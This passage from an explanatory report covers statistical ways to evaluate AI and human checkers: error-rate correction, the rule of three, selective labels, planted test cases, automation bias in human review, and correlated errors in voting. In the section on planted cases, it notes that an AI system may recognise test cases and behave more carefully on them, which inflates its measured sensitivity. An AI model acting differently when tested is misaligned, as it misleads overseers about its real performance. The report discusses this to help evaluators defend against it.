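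But if the true error rates lie outside the ranges, the estimate can stay biased no matter how much data is collected. Shen and colleagues analysed the simpler case in which the user fixes each rate at a single value. They found that when failures are rare, a mistake in the false-alarm rate affects the estimate much more than an equal mistake in sensitivity. At a failure rate of 1%, the effect is 99 times as large.

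### When error rates don't carry over

All of these methods assume that the verified cases resemble the unverified ones. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) examines what happens when they do not. In the paper, an AI judge reads the record of the actions an AI agent took to complete a task and decides whether the agent succeeded. Evaluators commonly measure the judge's error rates once and reuse them for every agent. But agents work in different ways, and a judge that does well on short records may do badly on long ones.

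An earlier analysis of AgentRewardBench, a public collection of web-agent records with expert labels, found that three AI judges recognised between 84% and 88% of the successes among the shortest third of records, but only between 18% and 48% among the longest third. Length may not be the cause, since long records may also come from harder tasks. Either way, an evaluator who applied the short-record figures to long records would overestimate the share of successes the judges recognise.

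Suppose the verified sample gives a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 90%, where a yes means that the agent succeeded. A new agent succeeds in 60% of its tasks but produces long records, on which the AI judge's sensitivity is only 45%. The AI judge says yes in 31% of cases, and the standard correction turns this into 28%, less than half the true rate. In general, if θ is the agent's true success rate, s₀ and t₀ are the sensitivity and specificity in the verified sample, and s and t are those for the new agent,

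Bias = [θ(s − s₀) + (1 − θ)(t₀ − t)] / (s₀ + t₀ − 1)

A second agent that succeeded in 50% of tasks and produced records like those in the verified sample would get a correct estimate of 50% and rank above the better agent. Fiedler demonstrated such a reversal on real data from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of exam questions, and warns that the wrong result can appear highly certain.

Ameur and colleagues tested the correction on four partly simulated agents and gave it the exact error rates for the calibration records. Its estimates were still off by as much as 24.5 percentage points, its 95% intervals contained the true rate only 1.6% of the time, and it never ranked the four agents correctly in 250 attempts. Asking the AI judge several times and taking a majority vote does not always help, because on the kinds of record where the judge is usually wrong, the majority is wrong even more often than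 a single verdict.

The evaluator can instead measure error rates separately for each kind of record, but this takes many labels. Ameur and colleagues divided records into 48 kinds by length, type of task and use of software tools. With 600 labels, only 21% of a new agent's records belonged to a kind that had at least five verified successes and five verified failures. With 4,800 labels, the share was still only 80%, and the average error was 7.7 percentage points.

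A random audit of the new agent's own records did much better. A statistical model uses the AI verdict and each record's features to predict what a human expert would decide. Experts label a random share of the records. The evaluator averages the predictions for all records and adds a correction based on the prediction errors in the audited ones. The correction divides each error by the record's chance of selection, so with a 12% chance, each audited error counts for about eight records. Because the selection is random, the result is unbiased even if the predictions are poor. In the test with 48 kinds of record, auditing 12% of the records reduced the average error to about 2 percentage points, regardless of the number of calibration labels.

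People running an audit often check the results as they come in and stop when the answer seems clear. This invalidates ordinary confidence intervals, which are designed for a single check. Ameur and colleagues simulated 200 audits and checked each one after every record, up to 3,000 records. The ordinary 95% intervals contained the true value at every check in only 53.5% of the audits. Intervals designed for repeated checking did so in 99.5%, but they were wider.

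These results are a strong reason to distrust borrowed error rates, but most of the evidence is simulated, and Ameur and colleagues have not yet run the full procedure on real agents with live AI judges. The procedure also treats the experts' labels as correct.

### What a perfect record proves

A checker may make no errors at all in the verified sample. If its true error rate is p and the cases are a random sample, the probability of n cases without an error is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

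(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If n verified cases contain no errors, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to surgeons who were reporting no deaths or complications in their series of keyhole operations, and said it was valid for more than 30 patients. With 300 verified cases and no errors, we can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%. To support a claim of at most one error in a million, we need about three million cases without an error. A single error raises the limit to about 4.7/n, so the same claim would then need about 4.7 million cases.

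The rule applies separately to misses and false alarms. To show that a system misses fewer than 1% of the cases in which a condition is present, we need 300 verified cases that have the condition. If one case in 1,000 has it, someone would have to verify about 300,000 random cases to find those 300.

### Why testing can't certify very rare failures

Engineers have faced this limit in testing flight software. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to test software required to have a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such software fails about once in 10 billion hours, so a test of a single copy would run for more than a million years on average before the first failure. Running 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years on average, and one failure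 is far too few for a precise estimate of the failure rate.

They then asked whether finding and fixing faults could shorten the process. In an earlier experiment with one program, the probability of failure per input fell from 98% to less than 0.1% as programmers removed six faults. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target. Finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years, because each successive fault causes failures less often and so takes longer to find.

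Testing can take less time for systems that seldom have to decide anything, such as those used for missile warning. If a system receives one input a day and a computer can test each input in a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli's formula reduces the expected test to 1.3 years. The test would still involve more than 400 million inputs, and someone would need to know the right answer to every one.

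Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by a different route. Suppose we know nothing about a program except that it has run for t₀ hours without failing. On their Bayesian analysis, which starts from a prior meant to represent ignorance, the probability that it runs for another t hours without failing is

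t₀ / (t₀ + t)

If a program has run for 1,000 hours without failing, there is an even chance that it will last another 1,000. To show an even chance of lasting a billion hours, a tester would have to watch it run for a billion hours without failing. The tester can justify a stronger claim only by starting with a strong belief in the program, and that belief needs evidence too.

The developer's record is the obvious source of such evidence. If a method has produced n sufficiently reliable systems in n attempts, the same kind of analysis gives a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) that the next one will also be reliable enough. After ten successes, there is still a one in twelve chance that the next system won't be reliable enough, even assuming it resembles the old ones. Littlewood and Strigini found that combining a good record with a long test helps, but not nearly enough to close a gap of several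 orders of magnitude.

They did not dismiss such strict requirements as silly. Even at a rate of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. They advised designing the surrounding system so that no single program has to be that reliable. British guidelines for nuclear power at the time let designers assume no better than one failure in 10,000 demands for safety-critical software, so plants also needed separate safety mechanisms.

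Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accepted that faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. They argued that other doubts, such as whether the answer key was correct, now limited what those tests could show. If human experts mislabel one case in 1,000, three million verified cases will contain about 3,000 wrong labels, enough to hide a real error rate of one in a million. Littlewood and Strigini also objected to readers who had taken a fixed numerical limit from their earlier work. How much anyone can prove depends on the system and the evidence available about it.

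### Decisions that hide their own outcomes

Even a large set of verified cases can be misleading if the decision determines which cases anyone can verify. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains this with bail. Courts use risk scores to predict whether a defendant will miss the trial or commit another crime if released. A defendant who stays in jail can do neither, so nobody learns whether release would have been safe. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. It also arises when a bank blocks a payment or when nobody follows up a clear scan with a biopsy.

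In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) describes encountering this problem while advising a company that made small loans. When a human officer approved a loan that the AI system would have refused, the company could tell from the repayment record which of them was right. It had no such record when the officer refused a loan that the system would have approved, because the loan was never made.

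Suppose officers approved 600 of 1,000 applicants and an AI system would have approved 650, including 550 whom the officers also approved. The company knows that 33 of those 550 defaulted, but it doesn't know how many of the other 100, whom the officers refused, would have defaulted. The system's default rate would be 5.1% if all 100 had repaid and 20.5% if all had defaulted. More applicants of the same kind would not narrow this range, because its width depends on how often the system would approve people whom the officers refuse.

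The range can shrink if different people made the decisions. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) presents a method called contraction, which relies on some decision-makers being more lenient than others. The researcher takes the defendants released by a lenient court judge and lets the algorithm choose which of them to detain until its release rate matches a stricter court judge's. The outcomes of the remaining defendants are known, so the researcher can compare the algorithm's failure rate with the stricter court judge's. This works only if the two court judges received similar defendants, for example because the court assigned cases more or less at random. It also gives no information about defendants whom the lenient court judge detained.

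D'Amour explains how *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) makes a further improvement by combining outcomes from both halves of a randomised bail trial, which gives narrower bounds than either half alone. Other researchers fill in the missing outcomes. One approach, described in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023), records a bad outcome whenever several decision-makers consistently reject a case, but this fails if they share a prejudice.

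Ignoring the missing cases can also make a system worse over time. In a simple example from *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026), the decision-maker retrains a model only on the people it accepted. All of them turn out well, so retraining pushes the model to the most extreme setting available, and the data contain no sign that this is a mistake.

### Random audits, delayed outcomes and planted cases

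The most direct remedy is to act against the verdict in a small random share of cases. A bank could let through 1 in 100 of the small payments it flags and see how many customers complain. If 10 of 200 such payments turn out to be fraudulent, about 95% of its flags on small payments are false alarms. The bank would let through some fraud that it would otherwise have stopped. A court cannot reasonably release defendants judged dangerous at random, and no commander would ignore a random share of missile warnings. For decisions like these, an audit can check the evidence and the reasoning but not what would have happened if the verdict had been ignored.

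Misses are sometimes easier to find, because the truth may emerge later. A cancer diagnosed a year after a clear scan may have been missed on that scan. A hospital that follows up all its patients can estimate its misses, although some of the later cancers will be new. The delay matters more for AI systems than it used to, because a developer may replace the model before the outcomes are known, and the old model's error rates may not apply to the new one.

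Planted cases avoid both the wait and the shortage of real examples. Airport security software inserts images of weapons into X-rays of ordinary luggage and records whether the screener notices. An organisation can test an AI system the same way by mixing cases with known answers into the system's normal work. This is especially useful for measuring sensitivity to rare conditions, since the organisation can plant 300 examples instead of searching through 300,000 cases. But the results apply only to the kinds of case that someone thought to plant. Staff must also remove the planted cases before anyone acts on them, or they could cause a false alarm, as NORAD's exercise tape did.

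An AI system may also recognise that a case is planted. The case might be unusually tidy, lack the normal background data or resemble a published example from the model's training data. Suppose a system recognises half of the planted cases and gets all of those right, but catches only 80% of the rest. Its measured sensitivity is 90%, although on real cases it is 80%. This could happen without any intention to deceive, because the clues that reveal a case as planted also point to its answer. A system that behaved more carefully when it detected a test would produce the same gap. Adding more planted cases of the same kind would narrow the uncertainty around the 90% figure without correcting it.

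The best protection against the AI system recognising planted cases is to use old cases whose answers have since become known, and to present them in the same form as new ones. The organisation can also train a separate program to tell planted cases from ordinary ones. If that program succeeds, the AI system could probably do it too. The AI system may still pick up on clues that a less capable program misses, so a random audit of ordinary cases is better evidence where one is feasible.

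## Does a human reviewer catch the machine's errors?

Many organisations have a person approve each verdict before it takes effect, and some laws require this. In experiments, reviewers catch only some of the machine's errors, and they also overturn some correct verdicts. Correct verdicts usually far outnumber wrong ones, so overturning even a small share of them can cancel the benefit of review.

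### When review adds errors

Suppose the machine is wrong in a share e of cases, and the reviewer overturns a share c of its wrong verdicts and a share d of its right ones. With only two possible answers, overturning a wrong verdict always corrects it, and overturning a right one always creates an error. The errors left after review are therefore

Final error = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)d

Suppose a machine errs in 5% of cases, and a reviewer catches 40% of its errors but also overturns 3% of its right verdicts. In 10,000 cases the machine makes 500 errors. The reviewer corrects 200 of them but overturns 285 of the 9,500 right verdicts, which leaves 585 errors and raises the error rate from 5% to 5.85%. The reviewer is about 13 times as likely to overturn a wrong verdict as a right one, but the machine gives 19 times as many right verdicts as wrong ones.

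Review reduces the number of errors only if

c / d > (1 − e) / e

The right-hand side grows quickly as the machine improves. The table shows the same reviewer, with c at 40% and d at 3%, checking five machines. The last column gives the largest share of right verdicts that a reviewer who catches 40% of errors could overturn and still break even.

| Machine's error rate | Error rate after review | Break-even value of d |
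|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14.4% | 10% |
| 10% | 8.7% | 4.4% |
| 5% | 5.85% | 2.1% |
| 1% | 3.57% | 0.40% |
| 0.1% | 3.06% | 0.04% |

A reviewer who decided every case without considering the machine's verdict would replace the machine's error rate with their own. A reviewer who is less accurate than the machine overall can still improve on it, but only by overruling it in cases where it is more likely than they are to be wrong.

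The formula counts both kinds of error equally, so it needs adjusting when one is worse than the other. In the rare-condition example at the start, 9,990 of the 10,940 alarms were false. This reviewer would cancel 3,996 of the false alarms and about 29 of the 950 real ones. Those cancellations do more good than harm unless a miss is more than about 140 times as bad as a false alarm.

The value of c is also unlikely to stay at 40% as the machine improves. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 online workers checked figures that an AI system had supposedly extracted from tables of companies' greenhouse gas emissions. The workers caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong cell, but only 31% of errors that took an understanding of the reporting rules to recognise. If a machine stopped making the first two kinds of error,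 the remaining errors would be the kind these workers caught least often.

Reliable automation can also make people less watchful. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review which found that people made more over-reliance errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Reviewers may lose skill as well. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of medical studies, describes 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland who began using AI to find precancerous growths in the bowel. In the three months before AI was introduced, they found such a growth in 28.4% of procedures. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4% of the procedures they did without AI. This before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes, such as a change in the patients.

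### How often do people accept a wrong verdict?

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, the best-known medical experiment on automation bias, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of suspicion for breast cancer. Each mammogram came with a suggested grade that was presented as an AI system's but that the researchers had chosen. The suggestions were right for all of the first 10 mammograms and wrong for 12 of the remaining 40. The last column below applies the review formula to those 40, taking c as the share of wrong suggestions that the radiologists replaced with the right grade.

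| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Error rate after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 38% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 36% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 29% |

The AI's suggestions were wrong 30% of the time. By this calculation, only the most experienced group did better than the suggestions, and only slightly. The first column of results matters as much as the second, because all three groups misgraded nearly a fifth of the mammograms for which the AI had suggested the right grade.

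The experiment can't show how much of the fall from 79.7% to 19.8% was caused by bad advice because, as Diagnostic Imaging notes, the researchers did not compare these results with the radiologists' performance without AI. Many radiologists might have graded some of the 12 mammograms wrongly anyway.

A later experiment also measured how often doctors made the same mistakes as the AI without seeing its suggestions. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) had 13 family doctors conduct 260 consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant produced suggestions in every consultation but displayed them in only some. When its main suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it gave a matching diagnosis 55.8% of the time, compared with 38.8% for doctors who could not. Most of the agreement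 with wrong suggestions therefore seems to have come from the doctors and the AI independently making the same mistake. The 17-point difference was not statistically significant, so the study leaves the size of the automation bias uncertain.

The assistant helped overall. Doctors gave up to three possible diagnoses, and the right one was among them in 74.6% of consultations when they could see the assistant's suggestions, compared with 62.3% when they could not. The cases were deliberately difficult, the doctors without AI could not look anything up, and the researchers' affiliations include the company that makes the assistant.

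A wrong no is especially easy to accept because nothing on the screen prompts the reviewer to look again. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI. On cancers that the AI had missed, their median sensitivity was 71% without it and 39% with it. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the readers looked at these cancers less often and for less time. This study is more direct evidence of harm than the BI-RADS experiment because it also tested the same readers without AI, although it involved few people and unusually many AI errors.

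The military evidence suggests less deference. Kahn and colleagues compared 236 US Army cadets at West Point with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or under, who had attended university. Participants had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice, described as coming from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

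In the easier rounds with wrong AI advice, the adjusted share who switched to the wrong answer was 8.3% among cadets and 18.2% among the public. (Across all the easier rounds with AI advice, right or wrong, the figures were 3.9% and 9.0%.) Both groups therefore usually resisted bad advice when they could see the relevant evidence. But the measure counts only people who changed their minds, so it misses anyone who began with the same wrong answer as the AI and kept it.

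### How often do people reject a right verdict?

The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, is to reject a machine's advice in favour of one's own judgement despite evidence that the machine is more reliable. It receives less attention than automation bias, but the formula shows that it can do more damage when the machine is usually right.

Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, measured how often the same doctors rejected unsafe and safe AI advice. In a simulated ward, 38 intensive-care doctors each chose drug doses for six patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and then saw a recommended dose that the researchers had presented as AI advice. Four of the six recommendations were safe and two were dangerously high or low. The doctors said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations,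 but also 29% of the safe ones.

In the experiment, where a third of the recommendations were unsafe, review at these rates would reduce the share of wrong decisions from 33% to 25%. If only 5% were unsafe, review at the same rates would raise the share from 5% to 28%. This calculation is too harsh because it counts stopping a safe recommendation as an error, and a doctor who rejects one safe dose may well choose another. It is fairer for yes-or-no decisions, where rejecting the right answer means choosing the wrong one.

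Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of trials and the public did so in 45.1%, and conclude that algorithm aversion was much more common than automation bias. Those figures are probably too high. About half the advice was correct, so they would mean that people rejected roughly nine-tenths of the correct advice. The paper describes an analysis of advice that contradicted the participant's first answer, but the number of trials analysed is close to the number of all easier rounds with AI advice. If the analysis included all those rounds, many of the apparent rejections came from people who had already answered correctly and had nothing to change.

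People who don't understand a question can reject a right answer as well as accept a wrong one. In one table from the emissions experiment, the AI's figure was technically correct, but workers needed to know that companies can report emissions from purchased electricity in two ways to recognise this. Only 21% of them handled it correctly.

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, wrongly overrode it.

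The US Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, supports a narrower claim. The ship's recorded data showed the aircraft climbing along a commercial route and transmitting a civilian code, but crew members reported that it was descending and took it for an Iranian F-14 fighter. On that account, the case shows that people under stress can misread or disregard correct data from a machine. It is weaker evidence of how they treat a machine's yes-or-no verdict, because the crew, not the system, identified the aircraft.

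### Do people and machines do better together?

A person reviewing an AI's verdicts can do better than an unaided person and still do worse than the AI alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but about 0.23 standard deviations worse than either the people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better.

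People and AI together tended to outperform either alone when people were better than the AI at the task, but tended to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. In another, on identifying birds in photographs, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the combination 90%. A plausible explanation is that people who are good at a task can also tell when the machine's answer is wrong. The losses were concentrated in tasks that required a decision, as the ones in this report do. Combinations did better when the task was to create something, such as a piece of text.

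Later trials with language models mostly fit this pattern. Sánchez describes a randomised trial in which 50 physicians worked through complex written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those using ordinary resources, and GPT-4 alone scored 92%. In a second trial, on treatment decisions, GPT-4 improved physicians' performance, but those who used it still did no better than the model alone (Goh, Bunning and colleagues, 2025, *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*). GPT-4 is now an old model, and a reviewer would find it even harder to improve on a more accurate one.

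One exception is *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomised trial in which students with a language model were more accurate than both the model alone and students without it. So a person doesn't have to be an expert to contribute, although one trial in one speciality is weak evidence for a general rule.

The best arrangement can also depend on how much harm each kind of error does. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024) had radiologists examine mammograms from 758 women, half of whom had cancer. Two radiologists read each woman's mammograms and discussed them if either had flagged them. They read the whole set without AI, then again with AI after a six-week break.

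| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Share of all cases correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists without AI | 81% | 67% | 74% |
| Radiologists with AI | 75% | 86% | 80% |
| AI alone | 69% | 96% | 82% |

With AI, the radiologists found 16 cancers that they had missed before but missed 39 that they had found, a net loss of 23. They also raised 71 fewer false alarms. In this sample, the AI therefore improved their decisions only if a missed cancer is no more than about three times as bad as a false alarm, and most patients would surely consider it much worse. Cancer is far rarer in ordinary screening, which changes this balance, so the large Swedish screening trial is better evidence for actual practice. The experiment is good evidence that the AI moved the radiologists towards its own mix of missed cancers and false alarms.

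### Do the proposed remedies work?

**Judging before seeing the machine's verdict** gives the reviewer an opinion of their own to compare with the machine's. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this and two other ways of making people think before accepting AI advice, in an experiment with 199 participants. When the results for all three were combined, participants over-relied on the AI less than those who were simply shown its advice and an explanation. Participants disliked the designs that worked best, so those designs could be hard to sustain in a busy workplace.

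People can still improve an answer after committing to it. Goh and colleagues showed 50 physicians a video of a patient with chest pain and asked four questions about the case. After the physicians saw GPT-4's advice, accuracy rose from 47% to 65% among those shown a white male patient and from 63% to 80% among those shown a Black female patient. The study had no group that reconsidered its answers without AI, so some of the gain may have come from having a second attempt.

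Judging first doesn't protect people from wrong advice either. Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, asked 94 radiographers and students to look for abnormalities in X-rays of the arm and hand. The AI was right in only 12 of 21 examinations. Participants gave an answer, saw the AI's feedback, then answered again. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong (9.6 points among students).

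The benefit of having two reviewers work separately depends on what happens when they disagree. Suppose the machine errs in 5% of cases, each reviewer catches 40% of its errors and overturns 3% of its correct verdicts, and the reviewers' mistakes are conditionally independent.

| Rule for overturning the verdict | Errors caught | Right verdicts overturned | Final error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer objects | 40% | 3% | 5.85% |
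| Either of two objects | 64% | 5.9% | 7.4% |
| Both of two object | 16% | 0.09% | 4.3% |
| At least two of three object | 35% | 0.26% | 3.5% |

Letting either reviewer overturn the verdict makes the result worse than no review. Requiring two objections makes review useful, because two people seldom object to the same correct verdict by chance. Calling in a third reviewer only when the first two disagree gives the same result as the last row, with less work.

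These figures are calculated, and none of the trials described here compared separate review with joint review. The figures also assume that the reviewers are independent, which is doubtful if both have seen the same machine verdict. Separating reviewers is of limited use if that verdict can mislead them both. In the mammogram experiment by Al-Bazzaz and colleagues, the second radiologist did not know the first's decision, but both could see the AI's score, and the pair still lost more cancers than they gained.

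The measured effects of explanations are discouraging. Rainey and colleagues showed participants a heatmap of the parts of the X-ray that had most influenced the AI. In examinations with a real abnormality, accuracy fell from 65.9% before the heatmap to 57.6% after it. It rose to 72.4% only when participants saw the AI's verdict and stated confidence. Festor and colleagues tracked the gaze of 19 of their 38 doctors, who looked more at the AI screen when a recommendation was unsafe, but no more at the explanations.

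One reason may be that many explanations don't describe how the machine reached its answer. Sánchez points out that common methods approximate the machine's reasoning after the fact, and that different methods can give contradictory explanations of the same verdict. A plausible explanation can therefore make a wrong verdict more convincing.

Telling reviewers how reliable the system is might be more useful, provided the information is true. Kahn and colleagues told participants either that their adviser, human or AI, had undergone extensive testing and training or that it was still being tested. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often after advice from the well-tested source (8.5% of the time, compared with 4.6%), while the public barely distinguished between the two. But the researchers assigned right and wrong advice at random, so the label was unrelated to accuracy. The cadets'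 response would be sensible in practice, but they would respond just as strongly if a supplier exaggerated its testing.

**Training and experience.** Cadets did better than the public, but not necessarily because of their military training. They answered in 2025 and the public in 2022, and they were already more accurate in the practice rounds, with 77% correct compared with 52%. In a more direct test, described by Sánchez, 44 physicians received either unaltered suggestions from a language model or suggestions with serious errors in half the cases. The errors made the physicians' reasoning worse, even though all of them had completed a 20-hour course on using AI. Since everyone had taken the course, the trial can't show whether the course reduced the harm.

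There is better evidence that experience in the task itself helps reviewers catch errors. The most experienced radiologists in the BI-RADS experiment corrected more than twice as many wrong suggestions as the least experienced, but they still gave the wrong grade more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a small simulation with radiology residents, also found much less automation bias at the higher level of training.

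Training could also focus on the specific system's mistakes. Before the study reported in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, readers reviewed 100 practice cases that showed the AI's decision alongside the correct answer. This seems more useful than a general warning about automation bias, because reviewers need to know which verdicts to doubt. But all the readers received this training, so there was no untrained group for comparison.

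**Lighter caseloads and other working conditions.** Tired or hurried reviewers probably miss more errors, but none of these experiments varied the caseload. Beck and colleagues found that workers who took longer caught more of the AI's errors but also rejected more of its right answers. The workers chose their own pace, so the slower ones may have been more careful people. The intensive-care doctors had no time limit and still let 17% of unsafe recommendations stand. A lighter caseload may be worthwhile, but it won't help with errors that the reviewer cannot recognise.

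The chance of a bonus had no measurable effect in the emissions experiment, where half the workers could earn one for being among the most accurate 10%. But workers rejected fewer of the AI's figures, both wrong and right, when disagreeing took more effort because they had to supply the correct figure themselves. Overall accuracy hardly changed, at 68% with this requirement and 66% without it. An organisation that requires a written justification for every objection should expect the same fall in both c and d. That would be helpful if the machine is very accurate, but dangerous if its rare errors are catastrophic.

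Without **access to the raw evidence**, a reviewer can judge only whether the verdict sounds plausible. The officials who stopped the operation against the Chinese ship found the mistake by checking the underlying information. But access doesn't guarantee that people will use the evidence or understand it. Workers in the emissions experiment always had the full table, but they caught 82% of one kind of error and 31% of another. The intensive-care doctors did not look more at the chart or the monitor after an unsafe recommendation than after a safe one.

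Whether a reviewer catches a machine's errors seems to depend more on how easy the evidence is to check than on whether it is available. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, reports earlier findings that people defer more to a machine as its output becomes harder to verify. Sánchez suggests this could explain why AI helps doctors find growths in images more than it helps them with open-ended diagnosis. A doctor can inspect a marked spot in seconds, but checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. Nobody has tested this explanation directly. If it is right, a machine should point to the line in a document or region of an image that would settle the question.

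An organisation can measure c and d for its own reviewers by planting verdicts that it knows to be right or wrong, but the proportion of wrong ones affects how reviewers behave. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues compared their radiologists' results without AI with the original decisions on the same mammograms in routine screening. Sensitivity was higher in the experiment (81% against 61%) and specificity was lower (67% against 98%). The original readers also had the patients' histories, but the researchers think their own radiologists gradually noticed how many cancers there were and became quicker to flag them. Reviewers who meet a planted error every few cases may be similarly alert, in which case the measured c would be too high for a machine that is wrong once in a thousand cases.

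## Do more checkers help if they share the same mistakes?

When one reviewer misses too many errors, an organisation can add more reviewers and let them vote. A program can put the same case to ten AI models in seconds. If the models err independently, the vote will be far more accurate than any one of them. In practice they tend to err on the same cases, so a panel of ten may be no more accurate than two or three independent checkers.

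### What the jury theorem promises

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet worked out how often a majority is right. Suppose an odd number n of checkers each give the right verdict with probability p, and their errors are conditionally independent. The probability that the majority is right is

P(majority right) = Σ C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k), summed over k from (n + 1)/2 to n

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k checkers out of n. If p is above one half, this probability approaches 1 as n grows. With three checkers who are each right 80% of the time, all three are right in 51.2% of cases and exactly two in 38.4%, so the majority errs in 10.4% of cases instead of 20%. With 25 such checkers it errs in about 0.04%.

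If p is below one half, voting lowers accuracy. Three checkers who are each right 40% of the time reach a correct majority verdict 35% of the time.

### How many yeses should it take?

Majority voting is one example of a k-of-n rule, in which the final verdict is yes if at least k of the n checkers say yes. The table shows the results for five independent checkers, each with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity.

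| Yeses required | Present conditions missed | False alarms among absent conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 0.03% | 67.2% |
| 2 of 5 | 0.7% | 26.3% |
| 3 of 5 | 5.8% | 5.8% |
| 4 of 5 | 26.3% | 0.7% |
| 5 of 5 | 67.2% | 0.03% |

Requiring unanimity almost eliminates false alarms but misses two-thirds of the real cases. Acting on a single yes misses few real cases but raises many false alarms. The American practice of waiting for both satellites and radar requires unanimity between two checkers.

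### Twenty-seven programs for one missile decision

In N-version programming, different people write separate programs for the same task, and the programs vote. Engineers once hoped this would make the programs' errors independent. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether they are. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs for a simplified anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. They worked from the same specification and were not allowed to discuss it with one another. Knight and Leveson ran all the programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

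Individually, six programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs. But two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 127 expected if failures had been independent, and on two inputs eight programs failed at once. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding. More than one programmer forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification for these faults, and programs from both universities shared them.

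Voting would still have helped a great deal. By the published counts, a program chosen at random failed on about 700 inputs per million. In a random group of three, at least two programs failed together on about 37 per million. That is 19 times less often than a single program failed, but more than 30 times as often as independence would predict. A failure here means an error in any of 241 results, most of them intermediate steps, so many failures need not have changed the launch decision. Knight and Leveson warned against reading the experiment as proof that the method doesn't work. They had tested only one problem, and they objected to reliability claims that assumed independence.

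Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't establish independence at the extremely low failure rates that the most dangerous systems require.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with programs written by AI. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), which compares the two studies, reports that 48 of the 69 AI-written programs passed the acceptance test and were then run on the million inputs. If the programs had failed independently, the expected number of inputs with joint failures would have been 6 for Pascal, 57 for Python and 6 for Rust. The actual numbers were 426, 424 and 424. Such similar totals suggest that the same few hundred inputs caused joint failures in all three languages. If so, changing the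 language did little to make the errors different.

### A limit that no number of voters can pass

Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, use a simple model to show what shared errors do to a vote. On each case, checker i has a hidden score:

Score of checker i = √ρ × W + √(1 − ρ) × ε_i

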